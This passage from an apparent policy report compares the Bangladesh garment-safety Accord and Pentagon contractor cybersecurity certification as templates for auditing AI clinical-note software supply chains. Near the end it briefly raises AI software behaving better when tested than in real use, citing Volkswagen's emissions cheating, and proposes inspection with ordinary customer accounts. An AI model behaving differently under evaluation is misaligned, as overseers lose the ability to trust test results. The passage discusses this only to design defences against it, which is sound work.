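The 2023 agreement runs for three years and, according to International Accord, renews automatically for another three. But IndustriALL describes it as ending in 2026 and expects new negotiations, and the International Accord website lists the 2027 fee for Bangladesh as "Subject to BSA Renewal", so the renewal may not be fully automatic. An AI agreement that renews automatically should state who can stop the renewal and by what date.

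### The company-led Alliance

In July 2013, some North American companies, including Walmart, Gap and Target, set up a rival scheme called the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It also inspected factories, published repair plans and cut off suppliers that failed to act. But no union was a party to it, so unions could not take members to arbitration.

When it closed in 2018, the Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. The Accord's figure that year was somewhat lower. The two figures are hard to compare because each scheme counted its own repairs and many factories belonged to both. Still, the Alliance did not give unions a right to sue, so its result is some evidence against the view that repairs depend on that right.

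*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 84 Alliance suppliers and 29 of the companies that bought from them. Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many committees existed mainly on paper. The buyers began enforcing the rule earlier at a randomly chosen group of factories. Those factories complied more fully, and their physical safety improved slightly. Well-managed factories improved the most. Boudreau found no sign that the enforcement reduced wages, employment or productivity.

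The trial is good evidence that buyers can make suppliers obey a safety rule when they check compliance and follow up. It doesn't show whether a binding agreement works better than a company-led one, because every factory in the trial supplied Alliance members.

### Which part of the Accord worked?

The Rana Plaza collapse led to binding promises, money for repairs, independent inspections and worldwide attention at almost the same time. The Bangladeshi government also changed its labour law and started its own inspections. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023) compared garment workers with workers in other industries and found that garment workers' conditions improved after the collapse, but their comparison measures the combined effect of all these changes. No one has randomly assigned brands to binding or voluntary agreements, and the brands that chose the Accord may have cared more about safety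 or had more to fear from campaigners.

The legal form seems to have mattered. The arbitration cases produced money for repairs that the brands had not provided before. Brands also resisted signing another binding agreement in 2021, which they would have had little reason to do if the earlier one had made no difference to them. This evidence doesn't show how much of the 81% would have happened without a binding agreement. Inspection and the threat of lost orders probably account for a good deal of it, since the Alliance had both.

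### A defence clause that relied on trust

Defence suppliers hold drawings, specifications and other "controlled unclassified information", which the government restricts although it is not secret. A Pentagon contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires companies with such information on their systems to meet a security standard with 110 requirements. They must put the same clause into subcontracts that involve the information, and their subcontractors must do the same.

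The clause also gives each company 72 hours to report a cyber incident. Bilateral contracts pass this duty down the supply chain, but every company reports directly to the Pentagon, and a subcontractor gives the company above it only a reference number.

Nobody routinely checked whether companies met the standard. Companies "only had to self-promise", according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for security-cleared staff. For the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019), auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen turned out to have expired contracts, no controlled unclassified information, or none on their own systems. The auditors assessed the other nine and found deficiencies at all of them, including weak passwords and unrepaired vulnerabilities.

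The nine companies were not chosen at random and are too few to estimate a failure rate. The findings about the Pentagon itself are more useful. Its contracting offices had no process for checking that contractors had the required security, and did not always know which contracts involved the information. A developer that doesn't know which hospitals use its model is in much the same position.

From late 2020, contractors had to score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110 and enter the result in a government database. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, entered 104. In July 2022 its consultant told the company that the real score was −142, but the company did not correct the entry until June 2023, after receiving a government subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

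The government brought that claim under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its loss from a company that knowingly causes a false claim for payment. It can also use the Act against subcontractors it has no contract with, which partly solves the privity problem. An employee who exposes the fraud can start the case and receive a share of what is recovered. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) drew on five audits between 2018 and 2023, and National Law Review's *DoD IG Report Provides Insight into Common Missteps When Protecting CUI* (2024) adds that the office had supported five investigations since 2022. Both numbers are small compared with the roughly 200,000 companies that supply the Pentagon.

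### Outside certification, and its suspension

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check compliance with the existing rules. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the programme's three levels. Companies with the least sensitive information assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. Those with defence-related controlled information need an outside firm to check them against 110 requirements every three years. For the most critical information, government assessors check another 24.

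In a bilateral chain, a certificate can replace repeated audits of the same supplier. Without one, a parts maker that sells to 20 defence contractors could face 20 separate audits, and the contractors might reach different conclusions. Under CMMC it needs one assessment, and every customer can ask for the same certificate. None of these companies has to sign an agreement with all the others.

The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four phases over three years. Phase one, which began on 10 November 2025, mostly relied on self-assessment. Phase two would have made outside certification a condition of winning many contracts from 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July 2026. *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026) reports that officials blamed the cost to small businesses and a shortage of assessors.

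The shortage was easy to foresee. The Pentagon had estimated that about 76,000 companies would eventually need an outside assessment, but in December 2025 only 92 firms were authorised to assess them. That is about 275 assessments per firm each year, or more than one every working day. GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had not documented how it would deal with too little capacity.

The quality of the assessments was also in doubt. The companies choose and pay their assessors, which is the arrangement that the Gujarat experiment replaced. Shaw's *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* describes a 2025 audit that found the Pentagon had not effectively carried out its own procedures for vetting the assessment firms.

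During the suspension, contracting officers must remove the outside-assessment requirement from current contracts, but the 110 security requirements and the duty to report incidents still apply, according to *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026), a note by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. The Pentagon now relies on self-assessment and checks by its own staff. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the government has also continued to bring False Claims Act cases.

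The Pentagon's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has an interest in the outcome, replied that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification". In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined several short- and medium-term reforms.

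Because the suspension came before phase two began, there is no evidence yet on whether compulsory outside certification would have made suppliers more secure. Some evidence suggests that self-assessment is unreliable. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, August 2026) reported that contractors doubted their own scores even as the scores reached a record high. A survey by Redspin, a firm that sells assessments, found that most respondents already had the outside certificate or were still working towards it (reported in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). The respondents may be keener on certification than the average supplier.

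### What an AI chain would need

The Accord provided four things: an inspector with access, published findings, a remedy members could use, and someone with the right to bring a claim. At first, the defence clause provided a right to claim but almost no inspection. The table shows how an agreement on the clinical notes could provide all four.

| | Accord | Defence cybersecurity, December 2026 | Clinical notes |
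|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Independent engineers | The company itself, with some government checks | Testers whom the governing body chooses and pays |
| Published findings | Reports and repair plans for each factory | None; the government holds the scores | Faults, affected versions and repair deadlines |
| Remedy | Brands stop buying; arbitrators can order a brand to pay | Loss of the contract; up to triple damages for fraud | Hospitals stop new purchases; a tribunal can order repairs or payment |
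| Who can claim | Unions and brands | The government, or a whistleblower on its behalf | Any member, and a patients' organisation |

The testers need access to the finished software, the integrator's logs and a sample of real notes that the hospital has de-identified. If they read 300 randomly chosen notes and find no missing allergy, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of notes have that fault. They would need a common marking standard, because the failure rate Fox and colleagues found for clinical notes varied greatly with how strict the reviewer was.

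Inspections don't have to cover every integrator every year. Suppose an integrator saves €40,000 a year by skipping its own tests, and loses €200,000 in sales if it gets caught. Skipping pays only if the yearly chance of getting caught is below 20%, so unannounced checks on a quarter of integrators would be enough if they reliably detected the problem. This would also avoid the queue that CMMC faced.

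The software shouldn't be switched off immediately after a failed check, because some clinics may depend on it. Hospitals could first stop buying new licences, then move to another product only if the integrator missed its repair deadline. The agreement should also help a small integrator pay for the repair, as the brands had to do for their factories. Otherwise the integrator has a strong reason to hide faults it can't afford to fix.

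The right to bring claims needs to be assigned carefully. The Accord's unions represented the workers who could die in a fire, and they didn't depend on the brands for business. Developers, hosts and integrators sell to or buy from one another, so each may prefer to overlook a breach. A hospital may also keep quiet if a complaint would reveal that its doctors had stopped checking notes. A patients' organisation could sign the agreement and have the right to start arbitration, and members' fees could cover its costs.

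### Software that inspectors cannot visit

A hosted model is in one respect easier to inspect than a factory, because a tester anywhere in the world can send it the same hundred consultations every night at little cost. But a developer can replace a model overnight, while a factory building will probably change little in the days after an inspection. A three-year certificate like CMMC's would therefore be nearly useless for AI software. Its certificate should name the model version and lapse when the version changes, unless the new one passes the tests.

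A supplier could also give inspectors a better product than its customers get. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce emissions only when they detected a test. AI testers should therefore use ordinary customer accounts and compare their results with notes from working clinics.

Hospitals also have less power over AI developers than clothing brands had over factories in Bangladesh. There, a few hundred large brands bought from thousands of smaller factories, so the factories had reason to fear a joint threat to leave. A few large developers supply the AI chain, and hospitals are a small part of their business. Two hundred hospitals acting together could put real pressure on an integrator that sells only clinical software, but much less on the developer. It may take a law or a very large customer to put enough pressure on the developer.

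Inspectors can examine a downloadable model's published file in detail, but they can't find every copy. The organisations running those copies have no orders to lose and may have agreed to nothing. The licence terms seldom reach the final application. Inspectors therefore have to start with a user, such as a hospital that has joined the agreement and lets them in. They can check the installed file's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and test the software as the hospital's doctors use it. If the hospital buys only certified products, an integrator that wants its business has to accept these checks, even if the developer doesn't know that either of them exists.
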